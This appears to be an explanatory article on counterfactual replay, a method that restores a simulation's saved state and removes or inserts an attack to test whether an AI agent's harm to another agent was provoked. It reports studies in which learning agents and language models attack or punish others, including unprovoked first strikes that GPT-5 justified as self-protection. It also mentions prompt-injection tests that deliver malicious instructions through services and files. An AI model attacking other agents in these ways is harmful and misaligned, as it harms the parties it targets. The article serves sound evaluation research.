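# Counterfactual replay as a test of whether an agent's harm was provoked

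## What the test asks and how a replay answers it

Counterfactual replay is a method for explaining an AI agent's behavior in a simulation. The researcher resets the simulation to an earlier moment, changes one event, lets it run on, and compares the result with a run in which that event is unchanged. When one agent harms another after an attack, the method can help show whether the harm was a response to the attack or would have happened anyway. The logic comes from causal inference, a branch of statistics. Many of the agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

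Suppose two agents gather apples in a gridworld, a flat map of squares on which each agent moves one square at a time. An agent scores a point by walking onto an apple, and apples take time to grow back. Each agent can also fire a beam that puts the other out of play for a while if it hits. At step 40, the second agent hits the first. The first agent later returns to play and fires at the second at step 55. The test checks whether the shot at step 55 depended on the shot at step 40.

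A recording of the game does not show whether the first agent's shot was provoked. The agent may have learned to hit back, but it may just as well have learned to fire at anyone near the apples, in which case it would have fired even without provocation.

The game is a standard one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version called Gathering, in which two hits remove a player for a fixed time. Firing earns nothing, so the only reason to learn it is to compete for apples. Researchers still use descendants of the game, now with language models as players. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of five agents, run by models such as GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, into an orchard where a hit sends an agent back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps.

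### The terms

An agent here is any program that takes in observations and picks actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick them based on what it observes. A player in the game Gathering sees only the part of the map in front of it and chooses among eight actions, such as stepping, turning, standing still and firing. Policies often involve chance, so the same agent in the same position may fire one time and not the next. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

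The focal agent is the one whose harmful acts need explaining, here the agent that fired at step 55. The other agent is its co-player. Melting Pot, a large collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, uses both terms. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes testing a "focal population" with a "background population" of co-players that it did not encounter in training.

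A provocation is a harmful act by a co-player against the focal agent that comes before the focal agent's own harmful act. The co-player's shot at step 40 is an example. A first strike is a harmful act against a player who has not attacked earlier. If nobody fired before step 40, the co-player's shot was also a first strike, and the focal agent's later shot was not. Both terms depend only on who did what and in which order, so anyone with the episode log can apply them.

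Harm is provoked if an attack made it more likely. This is a claim about cause, so a shot that follows an attack is not necessarily provoked by it. The term does not imply a motive. If being hit makes an agent more likely to shoot, the harm it then does is provoked, whether or not words like anger or deterrence describe anything inside the agent.

### Why a count of attacks is not enough

Suppose one agent fires only when fired upon, and another fires at anyone within reach. If each is paired with a co-player that always fires early, their logs may match shot for shot, giving the same count of harmful acts. If each is instead paired with a stranger that never fires, the first agent picks apples while the second still attacks. Someone deciding whether to release these agents among peaceful strangers needs to know about this difference, which the count from the first pairing doesn't show.

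Most of the usual measurements either mix first strikes with replies or do not look at attacks at all. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of beam actions divided by the time both players were in the game. They found that agents learn to fire more where apples are scarce or where a hit removes the rival for longer. This is a good result about scarcity, but the measure does not separate first strikes from replies. One map in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets agents defend a room of apples with the beam, but the behavioural measure is the number of apples left. *OpenSocialJax* mainly reports the points agents earn, how evenly they share them, and how long the orchard lasts.

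Attack percentages for language models also leave out what happened before each attack. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attacked in 83.3% of two-agent trials under extreme scarcity, and in 16.7% when the prompt framed the situation as a game. In one logged attack from the study, the agent said it attacked because it was low on energy and the other agent had not answered a message. That reads like a first strike, although an agent's stated reason is weak evidence of why it acted.

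It would not be sensible either to treat all use of force as the same fault and train it away. In one Melting Pot scenario, a single aggressive visitor joins eight resident agents that share territory. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports that residents that can still defend themselves do much better there than residents that divide the land just as fairly but can no longer defend themselves.

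Inferring from human behaviour whether an agent's harm was provoked is also risky. In public-goods games, players pay into a common pot and may then pay to punish each other. People sometimes punish generous contributors, which can be understood as retaliation for earlier punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that some language-model agents also punish generous contributors, but they do it from the first round, before anyone could have punished them. Their punishment therefore has a different source, even though it looks like the human kind.

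An agent may sometimes fire at strangers unprovoked, and do so more often after being hit. Its behavior is then neither wholly provoked nor wholly unprovoked, so the useful answer is a difference between two probabilities. The main difficulty is choosing which two to compare.

### Seeing an attack and setting one

Whatever in the game led the co-player to fire its beam may also have led the focal agent to fire. Comparing many episodes in which the co-player fired with many in which it did not therefore can't show on its own whether the attack provoked the harm. The comparison gives P(harm | attack) and P(harm | no attack), where the bar means "given that we saw".

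Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of evidence "seeing" and contrast it with "doing". Their example is a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of the patients and another to everyone else. Recovery depends on age as well as on treatment, and the older patients get the better treatment. With a difference of 20 percentage points between the treatments, 40% of all patients would recover if everyone got the better one, and 20% if everyone got the worse one. But in the clinic's records, nobody on the better treatment recovers, because those patients are all old. The recovery rate on the worse treatment is 25%, so a reader of the records would pick the wrong one.

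To find the true figures, a researcher has to assign the treatment without regard to age. In causal inference, the notation for this is "do". P(harm | do(attack)) is the probability of harm when the researcher makes the co-player attack, and P(harm | do(no attack)) is the probability when the researcher makes it do something harmless. Formally, the do-operator replaces the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant. In the apple game, the researcher overrides the co-player's policy at step 40 and sets its action to "fire" or "stand still". Every other rule, including the focal agent's policy, stays the same.

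Starting from the same moment just before step 40, the quantity of interest is then

P(harm | do(attack)) − P(harm | do(no attack)),

with "harm" meaning, say, that the focal agent fires at the co-player within a stated number of steps. A positive difference means that the attack provokes harm. A difference of zero means that, on average, the attack makes harm no more likely. The difference can also be negative, if the agent has learned to keep its distance from players that hit it.

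Bareinboim and colleagues call the third kind of question "imagining". It concerns something that has already happened, such as whether hard braking prevented an accident. The question about the shot at step 55 is of this kind, since the attack took place and the harm followed. Nobody can go back to the same moment on a real road and drive on without braking hard, but a simulation makes it possible to come very close.

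### Agent and world as one program

The approach goes back to Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a DeepMind report that treats an agent and its surroundings as a single program. They begin with the perception-action loop. The world is in some state, the agent receives an observation of it, the observation changes the agent's memory, the memory leads to an action, and the action changes the world. Chance can enter at each of these points. The report gathers all of it into one random seed, written ω, the number from which a computer generates its supposedly random draws. Four functions then describe the whole loop:

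| Function | What it gives at step t | In the apple game |
|---|---|---|
| w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω) | the state of the world | apples, positions, who is out of play |
| o_t = O(w_t, ω) | what the agent observes | the part of the map in view |
| m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω) | the agent's memory | what it retains of earlier steps |
| a_t = A(m_t, ω) | the agent's action | step, turn, wait or fire |

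With two agents, there are two memories and two actions, and W takes both actions as input. Déletang and colleagues say the method suits multi-agent systems, among other settings. An agent's memory can take different forms. In a recurrent neural network, it is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. The language-model players in *OpenSocialJax* work from text that includes their last 15 steps, what they have seen other agents do, and notes they write for themselves.

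Once the seed is set, the four functions are deterministic, so the same start and the same seed always give the same episode. Each step depends only on the one before, so a researcher who has stored the world, the memories and the state of the random number generator at step 39 can go back to that step and resume from there. This stored copy is called a saved state. It also allows branching, in which the researcher changes one value and applies the same functions to produce a second history from the same point.

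In the example, the researcher restores step 39 and replaces the co-player's shot with a harmless move. The function W then produces a world in which nobody hit the focal agent. The agent's observations and memory differ from then on, but its policy is unchanged. If it still fires at the co-player, the attack was not necessary for the harm in this episode. The researcher can keep the original seed to test this particular episode, or use new seeds to learn how often harm follows from that position.

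The replay has to branch before the attack to capture the attack's total effect. An alternative is to leave the world as it is at step 54 and rewrite only what the focal agent remembers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that this measures only the direct effect of what the agent is shown. The attack has already changed the world by then, since a hit at step 40 also moves the focal agent and leaves it with fewer apples.

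It is easy to forget to save the position in the stream of random numbers. In the same paper, Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured the effect of this omission by restoring snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The snapshots were identical byte for byte but lacked the position. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 cases with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 of 24 with a 20% rate. When the snapshots included the position, all 24 matched the original.

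This mistake is harder to make in many newer simulators, because they are functions of this kind. In *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of reinforcement learning environments, the function that advances the game takes a random key, the current state and an action, and returns the next state. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes the same design for a survival game and notes that identical inputs guarantee an identical output. Saving the simulated world then only requires copying a variable, though the agents' memories must be saved too.

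### What researchers have built so far

Researchers regularly use the separate parts of the test. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of why tool-using agents fail, restores the state before a chosen action, swaps in a different action and continues five times, then compares these runs with five continuations from the original action. *CounterPlay* (2026) goes back to a point before a failure in simulated traffic and tries again, branching among several learned policies at once.

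*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) shows why one has to run such branches for each case. In a physics puzzle with a catapult, removing a deflector ruined one solution but didn't affect another, while shrinking a ball ruined the second but didn't affect the first. An attack could likewise matter a great deal to one policy and not at all to another.

Two studies come closer to conflict between players. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays social-deduction games, in which players with hidden roles argue and vote. It saves thirty games at the start of each day, rewrites one speaker's wording, and compares the results with replays that have no rewriting. However, it edits manners of speech rather than attacks. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) does force a betrayal on a language-model agent, which then retaliates, but the game is a simple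 repeated one with no map.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run the full test on agents that learned to attack one another, which would mean restoring a state from before a provocation, removing or inserting the attack, and comparing how often harm follows. The central step, restoring a working mid-run state and continuing the same agent from it, is uncommon even outside research on conflict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failure. One coder found a single paper that takes this step, and the other found three.

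## Why harm that follows an attack may not be caused by it

Few studies restart an agent from the middle of a run, so most evidence about retaliation comes from logs of finished games. Researchers can take three kinds of measure from them.

The simplest way to identify retaliation is to count any harmful act that comes within k steps of an attack on the agent, where the researcher chooses k. In the apple game, the focal agent fired 15 steps after the co-player hit it, so the shot counts if k is 20 but not if k is 10. In games with rounds, a researcher can calculate the correlation between the punishment an agent receives in one round and the punishment it hands out in the next. A correlation near 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and one near 0 means that they do not. A researcher can also compare how often an agent does harm after an attack and after a peaceful stretch.

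*Emergence of good conduct, scaling and Zipf laws in human behavioral sequences* (Thurner, Szell and Sinatra, 2011) made this last comparison for 1,758 human players of the online game Pardus. The researchers classed messages, trades and offers of friendship as positive, and attacks, bounties and declarations of enmity as negative. Players responded to a negative action with a negative action of their own 27% of the time. They responded negatively to a positive action 2% of the time, compared with 10% when the researchers shuffled the order of events.

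A later review, *Virtual social science* (2018), concludes from these figures that people become almost ten times as aggressive immediately after bad treatment, but the logs aren't enough to establish that. Shuffling shows that the order of events matters, but it also breaks up any period of war in which everyone is fighting anyway. Thurner and colleagues also found that players tend to repeat their own hostile actions. Someone who starts a fight, is hit in return and keeps shooting adds to the 27%, even if they would have kept shooting without being hit.

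Window counts can also mislead when attacks are frequent. If a co-player fires so often that 85% of all steps fall within k steps of an attack, then about 85% of harmful acts will too, even if the focal agent ignores attacks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp met this problem in a collection of tests where malicious instructions reach an AI agent through an online service or a local file. Online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the instructions in 84.6% of the test tasks, so their large share of successes doesn't show that they are more dangerous. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behavior it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between the two routes.

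### A retaliation correlation for language models

The public-goods study from the previous section, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, calculates the round-to-round correlation for language-model agents. The agents run on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents play ten rounds together. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays all four agents 0.4 tokens each. The agents then see what the others put in and can give each of them up to 10 punishment points. A point costs the punisher one token and the target three.

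The study also measures whom the agents punish. Its "targeting slope" is positive if agents that contribute more receive more punishment, and negative if they receive less.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Retaliation correlation | Targeting slope, round 1 | Targeting slope, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 7 | −0.13 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
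| 14 | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The 1.5B and 14B models were the main ones that punished generous contributors from the first round. The 7B model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the game as a whole. According to the study, the slopes are unstable and need replication.

All six correlations are close to zero, which, according to the study, suggests that the models do not retaliate from one round to the next. But the example prompt for the punishment decision, given in the study's appendix, lists only what each agent put into the pot that round. It does not mention any punishment the agent has received, and it says that punishers stay anonymous, so even an agent with a strong tendency to retaliate would have had little information to act on. The software also failed to read some replies and recorded them as zero punishment.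 The study describes the expected effect on the correlation as small, but zeros scattered at random would pull it towards zero.

The correlation can therefore be low even when agents would retaliate if they knew whom to hit, and it can just as easily be high when agents never retaliate.

### When both players attack for the same reason

Suppose the focal agent ignores attacks. In each episode the co-player has one chance to fire, and then the focal agent has one. Apples are scarce in half the episodes, where each player fires with probability 0.8, and plentiful in the other half, where each fires with probability 0.1. The co-player then attacks in 45% of all episodes, and both players fire in 32.5% (half of 0.8 × 0.8 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1). So the focal agent does harm in 72% of the episodes with an attack, but in only 23% of those without one. This difference of 49 percentage points in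 the log arises because scarcity makes both players more likely to fire, and removing the attacks would not change how often the focal agent does harm.

Closeness can also lead to harm that follows an attack without being caused by it. The beam in Gathering travels in a straight line, so a co-player close enough to hit the focal agent is usually within the focal agent's range too. Two players that meet at an apple are both more likely to fire than two players at opposite ends of the map.

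Leibo and colleagues found that trained agents fire more where apples are scarce, so attacks and harm will be correlated in logs pooled from rich and poor maps. The evidence for language models is weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that the odds of a trading agent sending a misaligned message, such as a false statement, were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. When other models judged the messages, the ratio fell to between 1.10 and 1.36 and was no longer statistically significant.

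In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, the two agents start side by side, low on energy, with no food anywhere, so scarcity and closeness occur together by design. One agent's recorded reasoning mentions both that its energy is critically low and that the other agent has already attacked it. A window count would label an attack by this agent as retaliation, even though it might have attacked out of hunger anyway.

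If the researcher knows the common cause and the log records it, they can still get the right answer from the log. In the apple example, they can look at scarce and plentiful episodes separately. The focal agent fires in 80% of scarce episodes and 10% of plentiful ones, with or without an attack, so the difference between episodes with and without an attack disappears within each group. This only works if each group contains some episodes with an attack and some without.

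Déletang and colleagues ran an experiment in which that condition fails. An agent walks through a T-shaped maze to find a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and during training one type of floor always came with the pill on the left and the other with the pill on the right. In mazes that kept this pairing, the agent went left in 99.6% of runs with the pill on the left, so it seemed to be going for the pill. The researchers then varied the pill's position independently of the floor. The agent now went left in only 53.6% of runs with the pill on the left, and right in 47.3% of runs with the pill on the right. It had been following the floor, so it now found the pill only about half the time. Another agent, trained on every combination of floor and pill, still chose the correct side 99.6% of the time.

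Before the intervention, the two agents' logs would have looked nearly the same. Suppose a co-player attacks whenever apples are scarce and never otherwise. Its attacks correspond to the pill and the scarcity to the floor. No log of its games contains a scarce episode without an attack, so the researcher has to create such an episode.

### Agents that are hostile by habit

Some agents attack often regardless of what happens to them, and other agents may attack them often in response. This is enough to create a retaliation correlation. Suppose that half the focal agents are hostile and punish someone in 60% of rounds, the other half are mild and punish someone in 5%, and neither group responds to being punished. Their co-players punish the hostile agents in 50% of rounds and the mild ones in 10%. Across all the focal agents, the correlation between being punished in one round and punishing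 in the next is 0.26, more than twice the highest value in the public-goods study.

Among real players of Pardus, the balance of positive and negative actions varied far more than it would have if all had the same habits. Players with mostly negative actions also had shorter careers, averaging 2,528 actions compared with 3,909 for the rest. Thurner and colleagues suggest that others may have hunted them down, or that they may have left because they were lonely. If they were hunted down, they received more attacks because they were hostile.

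Some simulation designers build such habits into their agents. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulate a band of hunter-gatherers in which every language-model agent has a fixed moral type, from selfish to caring for everyone. In some settings the agents can see each other's types, so a selfish agent's type can affect both how often it robs others and how others treat it.

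Social scientists have the same difficulty when they ask whether friends influence each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives two reasons for it. Similar people tend to become friends, which researchers call homophily, and friends tend to share an environment. In the paper's example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and both gain weight because of their injuries. Concluding that one student's weight gain caused the other's would be a mistake.

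Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that separating influence from lasting traits requires strong assumptions about how people affect each other, about which traits the data cover, or both. They use simple examples to show that finding that A's behavior predicts B's better than B's predicts A's is not enough to show that A influences B. They also show that influence alone can make people's choices look like a product of their traits. In the same way, an agent that only hits back will look hostile by habit if it lives among attackers.

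Comparing each agent with itself removes the effect of habits that never change. In the example above, a hostile agent punishes in 60% of rounds whether or not anyone has just punished it, so for that agent the correlation between being punished and punishing is zero. But an agent's circumstances change during a game, and if its apples run out at the same time as its neighbours', this comparison is misleading too.

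### Timing and order

The window must also be the right length. Suppose a hit puts a player out of play for 12 steps, and the focal agent retaliates for 60 hits out of 100 once it is back. A 10-step window would include none of these retaliations, because the agent cannot act in that time. A long window includes unrelated harm. If an agent fires at random with a probability of 2% per step, it will fire at least once in 18% of 10-step windows and in 64% of 50-step windows, so with the longer window most attacks on it would seem to have provoked a response.

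In Pardus, the time between two actions ranged from milliseconds to weeks, so Thurner and colleagues counted actions instead of time. This avoids choosing a cutoff in steps or hours. But if a player messages a friend before hitting back, the message counts as a positive response to the attack, and the later retaliation doesn't count as a response to it.

A harder problem arises when the co-player attacks because it sees an attack coming. Suppose the focal agent is already on its way to attack in 40 of 100 episodes. The co-player notices in 30 of them and fires first, and it never fires otherwise. The hit stops the focal agent in 10 of those 30 episodes, and in the other 20 the agent attacks once it is back in play. The shots prevent harm, because without them the focal agent would have attacked in all 40 episodes rather than in 30. Yet harm follows 20 of the 30 shots, or 67%, and happens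 in only 10 of the 70 episodes without a shot, or 14%, which looks like strong provocation. Sorting the episodes to correct for this is hard because the log does not record what the agent was about to do.

Language-model agents have given self-protection as a reason for attacking. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), older models, including GPT-5, played a game in which two agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack an opponent that did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing and be attacked. Of 80 games in the basic version, 52 ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first period, before either agent had done anything to the other. GPT-5 explained in one game that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. In 27 of the 52 games both agents attacked at once, so the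 order of events does not show who was responding to whom.

In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same moment. One is the leader and picks a direction at random. The other copies it in the same step about nine times in ten. The probability that blue is the leader starts at 50% and stays there whatever the observer sees, because the agents mostly move together whichever one leads.

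The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. If red is the leader, blue will copy it about nine times in ten. If blue is the leader, it picks its own direction and goes left only half the time. When blue went right, the probability that it was the leader rose to 82%, and when it went left, the probability fell to 36%. A single forced move leaves much doubt, but repeating the test reduces it. By the same arithmetic, if blue copied five forced moves in a row, the probability that it was the leader would be about 5%. Economists use the same approach when they force a pricing algorithm to cut its price and watch how its rivals respond.

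### What logs are still good for

A log is enough to identify first strikes, such as the first-round punishments in the public-goods study and the first-period attacks in Chupilkin's game.

Researchers can also use logs to find episodes worth replaying. To remove an attack, they need episodes in which harm followed one, and to insert an attack, they need moments when the co-player could have fired but did not. A generous window makes sense for this search because a false candidate wastes some computing time, while an episode left out of the window never gets tested.

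Sometimes an agent cannot be replayed, and a log is the only evidence. This is true of the players of Pardus, of an AI agent that acts in the real world, and of one whose owner does not allow outsiders to restart it. Déletang and colleagues show how to estimate what an agent would have done in such a case. In their example, an unknown agent goes through the one open gate into a room with a red and a green reward, and takes the red one. They ask which reward it would have taken if the gate to the other, identical room had been open instead. To answer without a replay, they trained one agent to seek red and another to seek green, and started from the assumption that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. From the single observation, they calculated a 99.2% probability that it would have taken red in the other room.

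That figure depends on the unknown agent being like one of the two that Déletang and colleagues trained. They say that no meaningful answer is possible without a suitable comparison group. For retaliation, a researcher could train one agent that fires only after a hit and another that fires at anyone in range. But if the log contains only a hit followed by a shot, both agents would have done the same, and the odds between them stay at 50:50. The researcher could tell them apart only if the log also included a meeting in which nobody hit the unknown agent.

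## Removing the attack and inserting one

A researcher who can restart both agents can test the focal agent directly, without training similar agents for comparison. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write down a rule for choosing episodes, and apply it to the logs before running any replays. In the apple game, the rule might be "every first hit on the focal agent with at least 50 steps left to play".
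2. Save the state of the game just before the attack. For the hit at step 40, this is the state at the end of step 39.
3. Run on from the saved state with the original random draws and no edit, and check that the result matches the log at every step.
4. Edit one action. For removal, replace the co-player's shot with a harmless action. For insertion, start from a moment when the co-player could have hit the focal agent but did not, and make it fire.
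5. Run on many times with new random draws, both with the edit and with the logged action left in. The focal agent chooses its own actions throughout.
6. Count the runs in which the focal agent harms the co-player within a fixed number of steps, and compare the two rates.

Fixing the selection rule first stops a researcher from unintentionally picking the episodes that give the answer they expect. The rule also affects what the result means. A rule that admits only hits followed by a shot from the focal agent favours moments when the agent was likely to fire anyway and leaves out hits that made it keep its distance. Episodes chosen this way are right for explaining particular shots, but estimating the average effect of a hit requires all hits.

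*ReplayRCA*, a study of failing tool-using agents, replayed each candidate run five times from the agent's original action. It kept a failed run only if the agent failed again at least four times, because it needed stable failures to test repairs on. This rule and a similar one for successful runs reduced the candidates from 143 to 103. In a study of provocation, the same rule would exclude about two thirds of the episodes in which the agent causes harm in 60% of replays.

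### What the saved state must contain

| Part | In the apple game |
|---|---|
| The world | where the apples are, where each agent stands and which way it faces |
| Counters and timers | how long an agent will stay out of play, when each apple grows back and, in Gathering, how many hits an agent has taken |
| Each agent's memory | a recurrent network's stored numbers, or a language model's text history and notes |
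| Random number generators | the position that each has reached in its stream of numbers |
| Anything outside the game | files, running programs and online services that an agent uses |

Counters and timers are easy to leave out of a saved state because they may not appear on the map. In Gathering it takes two hits to remove a player, so if the saved state lacks the count, a second hit will count as the first. In the physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, many puzzles are solved only when two objects have touched for long enough, so the snapshots store how long each contact has lasted, along with positions, speeds and the physics engine's settings.

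Language-model agents that write and run code leave their state in more places. In some common set-ups, a rollback undoes only the changes to files, so programs that are still running no longer match them. *DeltaBox* (2026) is a system that saves and restores both the files and the memory of running programs on the isolated computers where such agents work. *Planarian* (2026) covers remote services as well as the agent's own machine, and can take a snapshot, roll back to it, and fork a second history from it.

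Restoring a snapshot does not unsend an email. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists irreversible operations and changing external services among the things a researcher cannot reconstruct from an agent's text history. Shah (2026) excludes real tools with side effects from *Causal Agent Replay*, a method for finding the step at which a language-model agent went wrong, and instead uses mock tools that give repeatable results.

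Without a stored copy, a researcher can rebuild the state by restarting the episode and replaying the logged actions up to step 39. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated societies. It repeats every agent's recorded actions up to the fork and refills each agent's memory, which by default holds that agent's actions from the last eight steps. The agents then start deciding for themselves again, in one branch with an added event such as a media campaign and in another without it. With a recurrent network, the researcher must also replay the observations, since the actions alone do not restore the network's memory.

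### Two controls

The check in step 3 has to be strict, because a faulty saved state can pass an easier test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used the same seed to restore five copies of each snapshot that lacked the position in the random stream. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, even though many of them departed from the original run. Comparing final grades did not reveal the fault either, because the grades never differed. A replay therefore has to match the original run at every step. *ReplayRCA* repeats all the recorded actions and makes an edit only if every observation matches the log byte for byte.

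An exact match may be impossible with a language model hosted on a company's servers. Shah notes that the output of such models varies even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make them always choose the most likely next word, but that a local model repeats its output exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. With a hosted model, the researcher can only check that restored runs and original runs behave alike on average.

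The unedited replays in step 5 are a different control, needed because harm may fail to recur by chance. The recorded episode contains harm by definition, but suppose only 60 of 100 unedited replays contain it, and 30 of 100 replays with the attack removed. A researcher who compared the edited replays with the record alone would see harm fall from 100% to 30% and attribute all 70 points to the edit, when 40 of them come from chance.

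Shah describes the same problem. Redrawing an early, irrelevant action also redraws every later random choice, which can change the outcome and make the action seem to matter. To avoid this, Shah blames the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome. Unedited replays address the problem more directly, because their later choices are also redrawn.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed documents on a large scale without this control. Their language-model agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For 1,000 questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. About 36% of the 23,322 documents helped the agent but were useless to a reader who saw only the question and that one document. They compared each rerun with the original run at temperature 0, which, as they acknowledge, does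 not make a language model perfectly deterministic. Some of the differences may therefore come from rerunning the search rather than from the deletion, and reruns with nothing deleted would have shown how many.

### Removal and insertion can disagree

Removing the attack tests whether the harm would have happened without it, while inserting an attack into a peaceful moment tests whether harm would follow. The two tests start from different moments, so the same agent can give very different results.

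Suppose the focal agent fires in 80% of episodes when apples are scarce, whether or not anyone hits it. When apples are plentiful, it fires in 60% of episodes after a hit and in 10% otherwise. Half the episodes are scarce, and the co-player attacks in 80% of those but in only 10% of the plentiful ones. Most attacks happen under scarcity, where they make no difference, so removing the attack from every episode that had one lowers the harm rate in those episodes by about 6 percentage points. Most episodes without an attack are plentiful, so inserting an attack into every episode that lacked one raises the harm rate in those episodes by about 41 points.

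Explaining why these two agents keep fighting requires the removal figure. The insertion figure is more relevant to anyone who plans to put the focal agent among clumsier co-players, which may hit it when apples are plentiful.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a separate quantity for each question. The probability of necessity applies when attack and harm both occurred, and it is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the attack. The probability of sufficiency applies when neither occurred, and it is the probability that an attack would have brought harm. Here the bar again means "given that":

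PN = P(no harm if no attack | attack and harm occurred)

PS = P(harm if attack | neither attack nor harm occurred)

Both quantities describe what would have happened in a particular kind of episode, so neither is simply the difference between the two harm rates.

### Harm in 60 replays of 100, and in 30

In the earlier example of the shot at step 55, the researcher restores the state at step 39 and runs 100 unedited replays and 100 in which the co-player stands still at step 40. The focal agent fires at the co-player by step 80 in 60 of the unedited replays and 30 of the edited ones. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points on each rate.

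If the agent ignored hits, it would have fired in about 60 of the edited replays too. If it only hit back, and the co-player did not attack later, it would have fired in none of them. The hit doubles the chance of a shot but is not the only cause. This result covers one position and one co-player, and a general claim about the agent would require averaging over many saved states.

The result doesn't establish whether the agent would have fired the recorded shot at step 55 without the hit. If a hit never stops this agent from firing, it would still have fired without the hit in 30 of the 60 cases where it fires after one. The other 30 shots depended on the hit, so the probability of necessity is 50%. If a hit sometimes does stop the agent from firing, the probability is higher, and the two rates alone are consistent with any value up to 100%. Again assuming that a hit never stops a shot, the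 probability of sufficiency is 43%, because a hit turns 30 of the 70 otherwise peaceful cases violent.

*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) describes this contrast with the common terms "effects of causes", which covers the difference in rates, and "causes of effects", which covers the question about the recorded shot.

A single replay that keeps the original random draws and removes the hit gives a definite answer, since the agent either fires or doesn't, but that answer depends partly on how the programmer turned random numbers into actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) explain in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that when policies are random, different models can fit the same probabilities and still imply different outcomes for a given episode had something been changed.

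### What to put in place of the attack

Every removal compares the attack with some other action, so the answer can depend on which action is chosen. *Causes and Explanations*, a paper on the definition of causes, gives the example of Susan, who fell because she ran to her music class rather than walked. If the alternative to running had been cycling, the answer might have been different.

The simplest replacement for the attack is to have the co-player stand still, which leaves the focal agent with the same target. A step sideways is just as harmless, but it may take the co-player out of the focal agent's line of fire. The harm rate could then fall even if the agent doesn't respond to being hit.

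Another option is to draw a new action from the co-player's own policy. Shah includes this among five kinds of edit, along with forcing an action, replacing an observation, rewriting the history and swapping the model. The new draw may be another shot. If the co-player fires in 70% of draws from this position, harm follows in about 51% of the replays, since 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51. The difference from the unedited replays shrinks from 30 points to 9, though the focal agent has not changed. The smaller figure measures how much this action mattered compared with what the co-player usually does there. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) similarly compares each logged action of an evidence-gathering language agent with one sampled from a reference distribution. This comparison is useful for improving an agent, but it is a poor test of provocation, because an attack by a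 habitual attacker will always seem to matter little.

*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, makes a much larger edit. It replaces all of one agent's actions in an episode with draws from a baseline policy. The result reflects the combined effect of those actions, so it can't show what a single hit did.

Replays in which the shot misses can separate the effect of being hit from the effect of being shot at. Suppose harm follows in 50 of 100 such replays. Of the 30-point effect, 20 points come from the shot itself, which the focal agent may have seen, and 10 from being hit. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether a miss counts as an attack. Having the other agent stand still is the best default for the main comparison, with the missed shot as an extra set of runs. Harmless placebo edits can show whether the focal agent reacts to any odd behavior.

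Insertion has a similar difficulty, because the researcher may force a shot that the co-player would never have fired. Déletang and colleagues point out that a forced action can start a branch the system would never enter by itself, so the researcher has to run new simulations from there. The branch may also be unlike anything the focal agent met in training. It is therefore best to begin with moments when the co-player sometimes, but not always, fires.

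These moments come at different steps in different episodes, so an event is a better way to define them than a step number. The simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* can pause when two objects touch or when one of them passes a given position. In the apple game, a researcher could pause the episode whenever the focal agent is in the co-player's line of fire.

### What the co-player does next

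After the edit, the co-player can either act freely or repeat its logged actions.

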